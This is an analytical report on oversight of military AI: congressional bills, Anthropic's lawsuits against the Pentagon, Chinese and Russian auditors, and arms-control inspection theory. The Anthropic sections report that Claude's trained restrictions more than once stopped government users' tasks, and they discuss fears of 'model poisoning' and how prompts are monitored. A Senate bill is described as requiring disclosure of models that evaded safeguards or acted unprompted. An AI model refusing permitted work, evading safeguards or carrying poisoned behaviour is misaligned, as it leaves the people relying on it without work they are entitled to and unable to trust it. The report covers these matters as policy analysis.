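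The Pentagon now uses AI tools from Palantir and xAI to automate some of the record matching and document preparation for its audit. Hurst, now the department's chief financial officer, told Reuters that AI lets auditors test more data, and called passing the audit "a time problem". He may well be right, but both companies also sell the Pentagon AI for other work. Independent auditors will need to check the output of the companies' software as carefully as they would check work done by people.

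### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues in her 2025 book *The Double Black Box* that AI will make secret programmes much harder to oversee. The outer box is the national security state, where Congress and the courts depend on the executive for information and often defer to it. The inner box is the AI. Its users and even its programmers may be unable to explain a particular recommendation, so officials who can see a decision may not fully understand it.

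In *The Double Black Box*, a Just Security essay that preceded the book, Deeks writes that overseers of a secret activity try to establish whether it was lawful, whether it was a good choice, who was responsible and what the justification was. AI makes all of these harder to establish. If the targeting aid ranked a clinic as a military site, the cause could be the company's training data, the Pentagon's target database, the model or the officer who approved the strike. Different organisations control these, and each would have a reason to blame the others.

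Congress might not even know that there was something to investigate. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, a review of the book, gives the example of an intelligence report that analysts produced with AI tools without the committees knowing. Patel works at the Brennan Center, which campaigns for civil liberties, and thinks Deeks's reforms could be bolder. Those reforms include:

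- a law setting rules for high-risk national security AI, modelled on the law that governs covert action
- regular reports to Congress, and prompt notice of certain decisions involving AI
- a ban on AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons
- a joint congressional committee on AI with permanent expert staff
- a review of high-risk tools by several agencies before anyone uses them
- an independent board of experts with clearances

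Deeks also hopes that allies, American states and technology companies will restrain the government, because it needs their help and they sometimes know what it is doing.

Patel's best objection is to the notices. A president approves a covert action or sends troops into combat on a particular day, so Congress knows what it should hear about, but command software may run continuously. If the Pentagon reported every target that Maven ranked, Congress would get too many reports to read, yet members would learn almost nothing from a single notice that Maven was in use. A law could instead require notice when a system gets a new purpose, fails badly or receives a waiver. That would work better, though someone inside the Pentagon would still have to decide what counted as a bad failure.

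Some of Deeks's models for oversight have weakened since she chose them. She based the expert board on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes and can read classified files. In January 2025 Trump removed three of its members, leaving too few to conduct official business. Patel suggested publishing summaries of the lists of high-impact AI that Biden's 2024 memorandum required, but Trump has rescinded that memorandum. By September 2025 Deeks had become more pessimistic about technology companies as a check, according to Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks’s New Book, The Double Black Box*.

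### Can insiders do the job?

There is a reasonable case that insiders with security clearances can oversee secret AI programmes. At the panel that the Virginia newspaper covered, Martin Lederman, a law professor at Georgetown, asked whether accurate AI would differ in kind from the secret techniques that intelligence agencies already use. Congress has long overseen satellites and code-breaking without members understanding the engineering. Testers can also measure how often a neural network is wrong without knowing why it gives an answer, for example by giving it a thousand images with known contents and counting the errors.

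This is a good reply to Deeks's argument about reliability, but the argument about responsibility is more convincing. Opacity does little to prevent testers from measuring software's average performance, provided that the test resembles the conditions of use. It is a much bigger obstacle to explaining a single decision, as a lawyer or an investigator needs to do after something goes wrong.

Military investigators provisionally traced the strike on the school in Minab to outdated intelligence in less than two weeks, which shows that insiders can quickly find the cause of an error in a secret targeting process. But earlier reviews had not corrected the error, and the inquiry began only after the children's deaths had become news worldwide. Investigators probably would not have traced the same error if it had destroyed an empty warehouse.

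The case for relying on insiders also depends on their being able to report bad news safely. Lederman told the panel that intelligence staff under Trump had to give the president the intelligence he wanted "or be fired". This was his own view, but the dismissal of Storch is a reason to take the concern seriously. In February 2025, Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. Cleared insiders can oversee military AI when they have enough staff, technical help and protection, but all three have become less certain since 2025.

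### Why oversight is weak

Clearances are the most obvious barrier, but probably the least important one for insiders. Members of Congress get access to classified information through their office, and the main committees, GAO, the inspector general and the test office all have cleared staff. Lack of clearance explains why a journalist can't examine the targeting aid, but not why so few of the people who could examine it have published anything about how well such systems work.

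Compartments hinder oversight more, because they divide information among people who all have clearances. One auditor may see the contract, another the test results and a third the record of strikes. Somebody has to put these together to find out whether the software contributed to a mistake, and need-to-know rules are designed to make that difficult.

GAO found in its review of purchasing that technical skill is scarce even where nothing is secret. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, although GAO has since built up a science and technology team. A lawyer or accountant can check whether the programme held a test, but it takes a specialist to notice that the test images all came from a desert when the military plans to use the software over a city. Deeks's joint committee with permanent staff would help most with this problem.

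Patel points out that chief AI officers inside agencies have to promote AI as well as make sure that it is safe and respects people's rights, while privacy and civil liberties offices have historically lacked the access and resources for their work. Separating oversight from promotion seems sensible, but a separate oversight office could be left out of managers' decisions.

Separately from state secrecy, a supplier may withhold its training data and the inner workings of its model as trade secrets, even from a customer with the highest clearances. Deeks warns, in a passage Patel quotes, that companies could misrepresent how reliable their systems are or resist sharing data with the government. The Pentagon can measure what a model does but may be unable to find out what data it was trained on. A company's limits on military use, which led to the dispute with Anthropic, do not solve this problem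 because they give auditors no right to inspect anything.

The speed at which the military adopts new models affects all the reviewers. The House subcommittee's draft would write Hegseth's 30-day target for new models into law as an objective, but the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. A model released in early December 2026 could therefore be in use almost a year before that deadline, and its successor might have replaced it by then. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who was also on the panel, warned that AI could let the executive act much faster than the other branches could respond.

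### What Congress is considering

In October 2026 two senators, the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand, proposed a bill about the companies that supply frontier models to the military. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that it would cover AI contractors with Pentagon deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some further conditions. The defense secretary would have 180 days to write the rules. Companies would have to disclose who could reach their models' weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), along with any sabotage or theft and any cases in which a model had evaded safeguards or acted without being prompted. The bill sets three deadlines:

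- 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights
- seven days to report a serious weakness or worrying behaviour in a model, once the company knows that it is serious
- at least every 90 days, a confirmation that earlier information is still accurate and complete

This would reduce supplier secrecy more than anything in current law. But the information would go to the Pentagon rather than to Congress or the public, and it would mostly concern the companies' security. If the military used a sound model badly, the company would have nothing to report. The $100 million threshold would also exclude a small firm whose software ranked targets for one headquarters.

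The House subcommittee's draft of the annual defence bill would create a central programme for reporting military AI incidents, including near misses and cases where a system operated outside its approved limits. Troops, civilian staff and contractors could report in good faith without punishment, and the programme would need a way to obtain relevant logs. After the most serious incidents, the Pentagon would have to confirm that any fixes in its correction plan were in place before it continued using the system. Congress would receive an unclassified report every year from 2027 to 2031, with an optional classified annex.

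The Minab strike shows how such a programme could fail. The draft's definition of an AI incident includes an event in which AI "causes unintended operational, safety, or security harm". If officers had concluded that an old database caused the strike and that Maven had only passed on the error, they might not have reported it as an AI incident. The near-miss clause is broader and could cover the strike, but only if the people filing reports interpret the definition loosely.

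The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a stricter text on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association, it would require autonomous weapons and military AI to keep records of target selection data and logic, let human operators supervise and stop them, and include a fail-safe for manual control. The text would also ban the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and it would set up its own store of incident reports. The targeting records would be especially useful to investigators, who could compare what the software recommended with what the officer approved. But the committee gave much of the testing work to the office that Hegseth had halved.

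The Senate Armed Services Committee also wants GAO to study the Pentagon's use of nondisclosure agreements and its protection of whistleblowers. These two studies in the Senate bill could matter as much as the AI clauses, because an employee who sees a faulty model on a secret network can lawfully tell an inspector general or an intelligence committee, but may not know that or may fear losing a clearance.

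None of this was law by early December. The House passed its version of the defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212, according to Williams (2026), in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*. The full Senate had apparently not passed its own by mid-October, when Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, were still comparing the House bill with the committee's draft. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, is a new text for both chambers to consider. Its research provisions cover the test office's deputy directors, the availability of that office's annual reports, and a trial of automated tools for protecting the data in AI systems. Clauses in earlier drafts often disappear at this stage, so neither version of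 the incident programme is certain to become law until the president signs an act that contains it.

### China's Party inspectors

The auditors and inspectors in China's armed forces all answer to the Party. The Central Military Commission has its own audit office and discipline inspection body, and it makes the rules for auditing the PLA. The civilian National Audit Office has no comparable role in the military. The National People's Congress, the legislature, approves the defence budget but publishes no detailed examination of military programmes.

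These inspectors can pursue even the most senior officials. In July 2023 the commission's Equipment Development Department, which manages weapons purchases, asked for tip-offs about procurement corruption dating back to October 2017. Li Shangfu had run the department for most of that period and had since become defence minister. He lost that post in October 2023, and the Party expelled him the following June for taking and giving bribes. It also accused him of corrupting the whole field of military equipment. Several other officers from the department and from the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, were removed around the same time.

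The dates suggest that politics influenced the inspectors' choice of cases. Zhang Youxia had led the same department until 2017, and the period covered by the request for tip-offs began just after he left. He remained one of China's two most senior officers for more than two years after the request before he came under investigation. Perhaps the inspectors had no evidence against him in 2023, or perhaps he was too powerful to investigate. Either way, whether an officer is investigated is only weak evidence of whether his programmes were corrupt.

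The purges are better evidence that internal controls failed for years. If suppliers could win contracts with bribes, some of the PLA's AI may be worse than its tenders and research papers suggest. The PLA publishes some signs of routine control, such as notices on its procurement website that suspend suppliers for rigging bids, but these reveal little about how the software performs after the sale.

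Fear of the inspectors could also make technical oversight worse. An engineer who reports that a command system doesn't work may be accusing a superior of fraud. A tester in the United States might lose a job over such a report, but in China it could start a criminal case or end up with an officer who is trying to avoid one. Outsiders can't tell how often this keeps bad news from reaching senior leaders, but Xi has good reason to doubt some of what he hears about his forces.

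### Russia's auditors and prosecutors

Russia's Accounts Chamber, which resembles GAO on paper, audits federal spending, including secret items, and reports to parliament. Its findings on the secret items stay classified, and members of parliament consider the secret parts of the budget in closed sessions. Since May 2024 the chamber's chairman has been Boris Kovalchuk, a former energy executive whose father is a close friend of Putin. The chamber may audit military accounts competently, but outsiders cannot compare its findings with what the defence ministry did afterwards.

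Prosecutions reveal more. In April 2024, shortly before Putin replaced the defence minister, investigators arrested Timur Ivanov, a deputy minister who had overseen military construction. A court sentenced him to 13 years for embezzlement in July 2025. Vadim Shamarin, who ran the armed forces' communications directorate, received seven years for taking 36 million roubles in bribes from a telephone factory that wanted larger state contracts. The Federal Security Service, whose military counterintelligence officers work inside the armed forces, has played a leading role in such cases.

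Shamarin's case is the closest of these to military AI, since drones and command software depend on communications equipment. It shows that investigators can follow money into a secret part of the ministry, at least once its leaders have lost political protection. The charges were about who paid whom and did not reveal whether the factory's equipment worked at the front. No published Russian case appears to have tested a military AI system in this way.

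## What the Anthropic lawsuits show about suppliers and military use

A lawsuit can reveal facts that auditors know but keep classified, because each side has to give the judge evidence. In March 2026 Anthropic sued the Pentagon in two courts for labelling it a "supply chain risk". The rulings describe in unusual detail what an AI company can see and control after the military installs its model on a classified network, but they contain very little about what the military did with the model.

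### From contract to exclusion

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance while those limits were in force, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

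In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to the GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. From December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, exchanged draft wording by email.

Amodei defended the limit on lethal autonomous warfare by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough for it, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

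Hegseth's January strategy memo then made "any lawful use" a standard term for the Pentagon's AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry for national defence, to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

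The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. On social media, Hegseth also barred all military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company. Michael set out the formal justification in a four-page memo on 2 March. Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March, and the Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract wording: "I think we are very close here."

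### Two laws and two results

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can hear challenges under the newer one, so Anthropic sued there as well as in San Francisco.

| | San Francisco district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon (2–1) |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
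| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for public criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice | Anthropic had no proper chance to respond beforehand | Anthropic received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond |

Judge Rita Lin, who decided the San Francisco case, held that the older law covers covert sabotage, not open disagreement over contract terms. She also found that the Pentagon had broken its own procedures. Hegseth had to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, but his letters did not discuss any. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

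The D.C. Circuit had been less sympathetic from the start. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in the wartime supply of AI, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

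Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone may "sabotage", "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise manipulate" a product to "deny" or disrupt its use. Katsas gave "manipulate" and "deny" ordinary dictionary meanings that do not require a bad motive. He wrote that the test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court.

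The majority then applied that test to three facts set out at the start of the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). First, Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude. Second, those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. Third, a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work as needed. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority as saying that the president and the defense secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks".

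Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the meaning of "supply chain risk". She concluded from the law's wording and legislative history that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a security risk just by being willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

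The text gives each side some support. In 2018 Congress wrote "any person" where the older law said "an adversary", which makes it harder to argue that only enemies can pose a risk. But "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and courts often read a general word in light of the specific ones before it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

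The two courts disagreed most directly on free speech, though they reviewed different government actions. Lin considered Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings, which the government conceded had no basis in statute. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under the 2018 law. That difference explains some of the disagreement, but the judges also drew different conclusions about why the Pentagon acted.

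On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing by the panel or the full court. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. In the San Francisco case, the government had appealed an earlier injunction, but both sides agreed to wait for the D.C. Circuit before arguing that appeal.

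The Pentagon moved work off Claude without waiting for the courts to rule. Michael told reporters in September that about 90% of its classified AI work had moved to other models, and that the work on the Maven Smart System had moved months earlier (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A victory for Anthropic would remove the label but would not oblige the military to use Claude again.

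### What Anthropic could see and stop

In his March memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic answered with sworn statements from its chief science officer and its head of public sector work. The table gives their account of Claude Gov, the version for national security users.

| Question | Answer in the record |
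|---|---|
| Can Anthropic read the military's prompts? | No |
| Does any software monitor them? | Yes, it gives prompts risk scores, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the software can't block anything |
| Can Anthropic alter or shut down an installed model? | No |
| Can it send an update? | Only by training a new model, which the Pentagon must approve before use |
| Who tests a new model? | The Pentagon and outside cloud providers, using prompts that imitate real tasks |
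| Can Anthropic enforce its limits on use? | Only through the contract |

These statements are credible, although they came from only one side. The Pentagon runs the networks and had a strong reason to dispute the statements, but it offered no evidence that Anthropic could access the networks. Its lawyers later wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

The government's argument changed accordingly. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from new versions of the model, which government lawyers later called "model poisoning". Lin treated the change as a sign that the original reason was a pretext. At the D.C. Circuit hearing, Katsas thought part of the worry remained even without a remote off switch, because "the model is unpredictable", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on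 Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

A supplier therefore has almost all of its technical influence before delivery. Anthropic can train a model to refuse certain requests, and the effects of that training remain when the model runs on a closed network. This makes the majority's concern about built-in restrictions more plausible than the memo's concern about sabotage during a battle. But one of the main examples of a refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, involved the ordinary commercial model rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it. The military can also find many refusals by testing, if its test prompts resemble the requests troops will make.

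After delivery, Anthropic has to rely on others to tell it how Claude is used. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had "questioned" Claude's use in a military operation while talking to a software vendor that supports such operations. Lin found nothing in the record to show whether the executive doubted that the use was legal, moral or within Claude's abilities. Before the exclusion, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. The episode shows that a supplier may learn how its model is being used through informal conversations.

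The San Francisco ruling describes careful testing before a model is deployed, but no independent check afterwards on whether users obeyed the two limits. Someone in the government could presumably read the risk scores, and inspectors general have the legal powers described earlier. If a unit had used Claude on a secret network to monitor Americans, Anthropic would probably have found out only from an insider, a contractor or the press.

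### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's case rests on democratic authority and reliability in combat. Voters choose a president, who appoints the defense secretary, while Anthropic's executives answer to its board and shareholders. Officers also need to know that a tool will work. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to a limit. Lin's account suggests they meant this as a concession, but the procedure is unworkable for a unit under fire. The government's lawyer also told the D.C. Circuit that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines".

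Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. It argued that a supplier knows how its own product fails and may decline to sell it for work it considers unsafe. If the Pentagon dislikes the terms, it can buy from another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. Anthropic wrote in its brief that Hegseth "did not discover malicious code, hidden access, or covert ties to a foreign adversary" (quoted in MLex's *Anthropic tells DC Circuit Trump administration violated constitutional rights*, 2026).

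These positions are easier to reconcile than the two sides' rhetoric suggests, because the Pentagon can refuse to buy a model with restrictions and a company can refuse to sell one without them. Reconciling them is harder when the military already depends on a product, especially one inside another contractor's software. The Pentagon argued that ordinary procurement rules would not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor. Lin replied that those rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded firms, but the rule she cited makes an exception for commercial off-the-shelf products, which might cover some uses of Claude.

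Michael has since called it a mistake to rely on any single company's model. With several suppliers, the military loses less when one refuses, because another can take over the work. This also makes each refusal less effective as a restraint.

Refusing can also be expensive. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures, if they took full effect, would cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and billions of dollars in 2026 alone. The San Francisco injunction prevented much of the damage. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment, so other suppliers may accept terms they would otherwise have resisted.

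### Terms that other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, and later published extracts. The published terms allow the military to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added wording against the deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. In a leaked internal message, Amodei called the agreement's safeguards "safety theater", but as the head of a competitor he was not a neutral judge.

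Google has not published its classified agreement. Press reports in April said that it permits any lawful government purpose. The agreement reportedly states that the model isn't intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no veto over lawful operations. xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful uses" standard in February and has published no terms of its own. The Pentagon's May list of suppliers names SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

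OpenAI's published limit on weapons depends on what the law and Pentagon policy require, while Anthropic's two limits applied even where a use was legal. The government could therefore loosen OpenAI's limit without changing the contract, for example if the Pentagon's revision of Directive 3000.09 required less human control.

OpenAI says that it delivers its models only through the cloud, keeps control of its safety filters and has security-cleared staff involved in the work. In theory, this lets it see more of how the military uses its models than Anthropic could. Outsiders can't check how much those staff see, and under Trump's June memorandum those staff could not switch a system off over a breach without government approval. The Banks and Gillibrand bill would not give companies a right to see how the military uses their models.

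### How much the record leaves out

Secrecy hindered these cases less than it might have. The government filed the whole administrative record on the public docket in San Francisco. The Clearinghouse's list of D.C. Circuit filings, which runs to late August, has no entry marked as sealed or classified. The parties could argue about contract terms and how the software works without revealing any targets.

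That is also why the record contains so little about military use. Lin's ruling does not identify the operation that the Anthropic executive asked about. It contains no prompts or usage logs, and it does not establish whether the military ever broke either limit. Michael's declarations describe the Pentagon's fears about Claude but do not cover its experience using Claude in combat.

Anthropic's case is also weak evidence about other suppliers. Anthropic supplied its models through partner platforms in 2025 and 2026, and a company that runs its own classified cloud service might see more of how the military uses its models. The courts did not examine other suppliers' contracts in detail. A supplier that accepts the Pentagon's terms has no reason to sue, so the public learns least about the agreements that work smoothly.

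### Refusal in China and Russia

Chinese companies can avoid some military work by not bidding for it, but refusing is much harder once the state insists. China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, and its defence mobilisation law lets the state requisition civilian property. A company would also struggle to challenge such demands in court, because the Administrative Litigation Law bars courts from hearing complaints about acts of state in national defence. No Chinese AI company is publicly known to have sued the PLA over the military's use of a model.

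Some Chinese manufacturers have announced limits on military use of their products. The drone maker DJI suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine in 2022 to keep its drones out of combat, but both armies continued to get them through other sellers. Unitree signed a pledge that year not to arm its robots. In 2024 Chinese state television showed soldiers training with a rifle-carrying robot dog that resembled a Unitree model, and the company said it did not sell to the PLA. Developers of open-weight AI have even less control over who uses their products.

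Russian law is more explicit. A July 2022 law on special economic measures bars companies from refusing defence contracts needed for the armed forces' operations abroad. That year, parliament also made some refusals to sign defence contracts a crime. A software firm could try to delay, or its engineers could leave the country, as many did in 2022. But the firm could not safely publish a list of military uses it prohibits and then sue the defence ministry for punishing it.

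American companies do not have an absolute right to refuse either. Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act, but the courts never had to decide whether he could, because he excluded the company instead. Anthropic still refused in public, kept selling to other customers and won in one of two courts. No comparable public dispute is known in China or Russia, which may mean suppliers there rarely object or object only in private.

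## Why rival states resist inspection

A court can order the Pentagon to disclose records to an American company, but a rival state such as China or Russia has to negotiate for access. States have seldom granted such access for weapons of any kind, mainly, according to political scientists, because inspectors could learn other military secrets while inspecting. The diplomatic record on military AI is consistent with that explanation but does not prove it, because the three states have not yet begun to argue about inspectors.

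### What inspection reveals besides cheating

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), Coe and Vaynman argue that states often refuse inspection because inspectors checking for cheating would also learn things that help an attacker, such as a base's weak points. They use this to explain why rivals rarely agree to keep the same balance of power with fewer weapons, even though arming is expensive and both sides should gain from such a deal. Fear of secret cheating is the usual explanation, but a state could remove that fear by letting the other side inspect.

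In one model, a state (the host) may try to arm in secret, and another (the inspecting state) can respond with war, sanctions or a build-up of its own. Inspections make cheating easier to catch, but they can also improve the inspecting state's prospects in a war. A deal therefore has to reveal enough to deter the host from cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned.

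An example with invented numbers shows how these requirements can conflict. Suppose the disputed stakes are worth 1 unit per period, and both states value each period at 0.9 times the one before. The stakes are then worth 10 units over all periods.

- A fight now would give the inspecting state 5 and the host 3, and destroy 2.
- Each period of secret arming costs the host 0.1 and has a 30% chance of success. Once armed, the host could secure 7.5.
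- Without inspectors, satellites and spies catch an attempt 20% of the time.
- Each further 10 percentage points of detection moves 0.2 units in a fight from the host to the inspecting state.

With no deal, the inspecting state would rather fight now than wait for the host to arm. Let τ be the chance of catching an attempt, and let H and I be what the host and the inspecting state would get from a fight once inspectors are in. The host complies only if it expects to lose at least as much from cheating as it expects to gain:

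0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7τ) × 2 ≥ 0.9 × 0.3 × (7.5 − H) − 0.1

The largest reward an arms deal can offer a state is the value saved by avoiding war. A state that accepts inspection loses that reward if inspectors catch it trying to arm, or if it succeeds and its new arms become visible.

Each state must also do at least as well under the deal as it would by openly breaking it. The inspecting state could attack next period, which is worth 0.9 × I today. The host could expel the inspectors and start arming, which is worth 0.9 × (0.3 × 7.5 + 0.7 × 3) − 0.1, or about 3.8. Those two amounts plus the 1 unit at stake in the current period cannot exceed the 10 available, so I can be at most 5.76.

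| Chance of detection | Host's expected loss from cheating | Host's expected gain | Host complies? | Inspecting state's value in a fight | Safe for the host? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no inspectors) | 0.79 | 1.12 | No | 5.0 | Yes |
| 50% | 1.17 | 1.28 | No | 5.6 | Yes |
| 60% | 1.30 | 1.33 | No | 5.8 | No |
| 70% | 1.42 | 1.39 | Yes | 6.0 | No |
| 90% | 1.67 | 1.49 | Yes | 6.4 | No |

Inspections need at least a 65% chance of detecting cheating to deter the host state, but the host is safe only if that chance is 58% or lower, so no level of inspection works. If inspections leaked less, so that each 10-point increase in detection shifted only 0.1 units, any detection chance from 53% to 96% would support a deal. Designing inspections that leak less can therefore help negotiators make more progress than demanding more inspections.

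There is good historical evidence that states resist inspections because of what rivals might learn. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not aircraft or land forces. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how few supplies it had. In the early 1980s, American officials proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere and at any time, then concluded that they could not accept the same inspections at home. Negotiators designed narrower checks, and the two sides agreed on a treaty in 1987. Coe and Vaynman also attribute Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors before the 2003 war to Saddam Hussein's fear that inspections would help the United States overthrow him.

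These cases show that the trade-off can block a deal, but not that it usually does, because Coe and Vaynman chose the cases and other causes were at work in each. The model's most surprising result is that if inspections leaked nothing useful, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the host could admit enough inspectors to make detection certain. That result is doubtful for AI. Inspectors might be certain to detect cheating at a missile factory, but this is much harder to imagine for software that an engineer can copy or retrain in an afternoon.

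Military AI looks hard to inspect without exposing secrets. A unit can quickly adapt a model it already has, so an inspector would have to look often and closely. Anyone who tested a targeting model for a banned function would also learn which vehicles it fails to recognise. The risk could be greater at sites such as the planned AI Arsenal centres, where the chips would share a building with closely held intelligence.

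Coe and Vaynman suggest three things that could ease the trade-off: a trusted third party that reports only whether a state is complying, better remote sensing, and more open societies. A state with a free press and civilian-run sites has fewer secrets that inspectors could expose. This implies that inspections would expose more in China and Russia than in the United States, although American openness does not extend to secret networks. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that their main results also hold when both sides can arm.

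### Technologies that look alike and are everywhere

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines which technologies make the trade-off worst. Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so the paper uses two variables instead of a simple "dual use" label.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use of a technology. It depends on what the technology looks like, how developers make it, how users deploy it and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. When distinguishability is low, inspectors have to look more closely.

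Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It depends partly on how cheap it is to add another use. When integration is high, inspectors checking one item are likely to learn about many others.

Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapon technologies, some of which changed category over time, and compared them with the record of negotiations.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
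|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles after 1970: agreements with few technical obstacles | Warships and combat aircraft: agreements that relied on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones, anti-satellite weapons: almost no agreements |

They call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". The one agreement in it, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no system for verifying compliance.

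The best evidence comes from technologies whose military and civilian uses became easier or harder to tell apart. In 1964 American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the military missiles were in underground silos and looked different from space rockets, and the two sides agreed on limits without inspections. Military and civilian uses of satellites became harder to distinguish. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also disable it, and satellites supported much of what both armed forces did. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. Relations between the superpowers also changed in these years, but the anti-satellite talks stalled on verification while the same governments were agreeing on missile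 limits.

The study's 24 technologies don't include AI, because it leaves out anything that only forms part of a weapon or improves one, but Vaynman and Volpe apply their variables to AI in their conclusion. They expect military AI to be hard to tell from civilian AI, since any sign of its purpose would be hidden in the code, and they expect both armed forces and companies to use AI widely. This combination puts AI in the dead zone, and they call the obstacles to controlling it "insurmountable".

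The classification seems right for most of the software described so far. The PLA runs the same Qwen models as Airbnb, and GenAI.mil offers soldiers ordinary commercial chatbots. But "insurmountable" is a forecast that treats AI as one technology. Verifying a limit on very large computing sites would depend on counting chips, which are physical objects, while verifying a ban on certain military uses would require examining the software. Politics also affects whether states agree to limits. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), Vaynman's later book finds that leadership changes and unrest can create opportunities for arms control.

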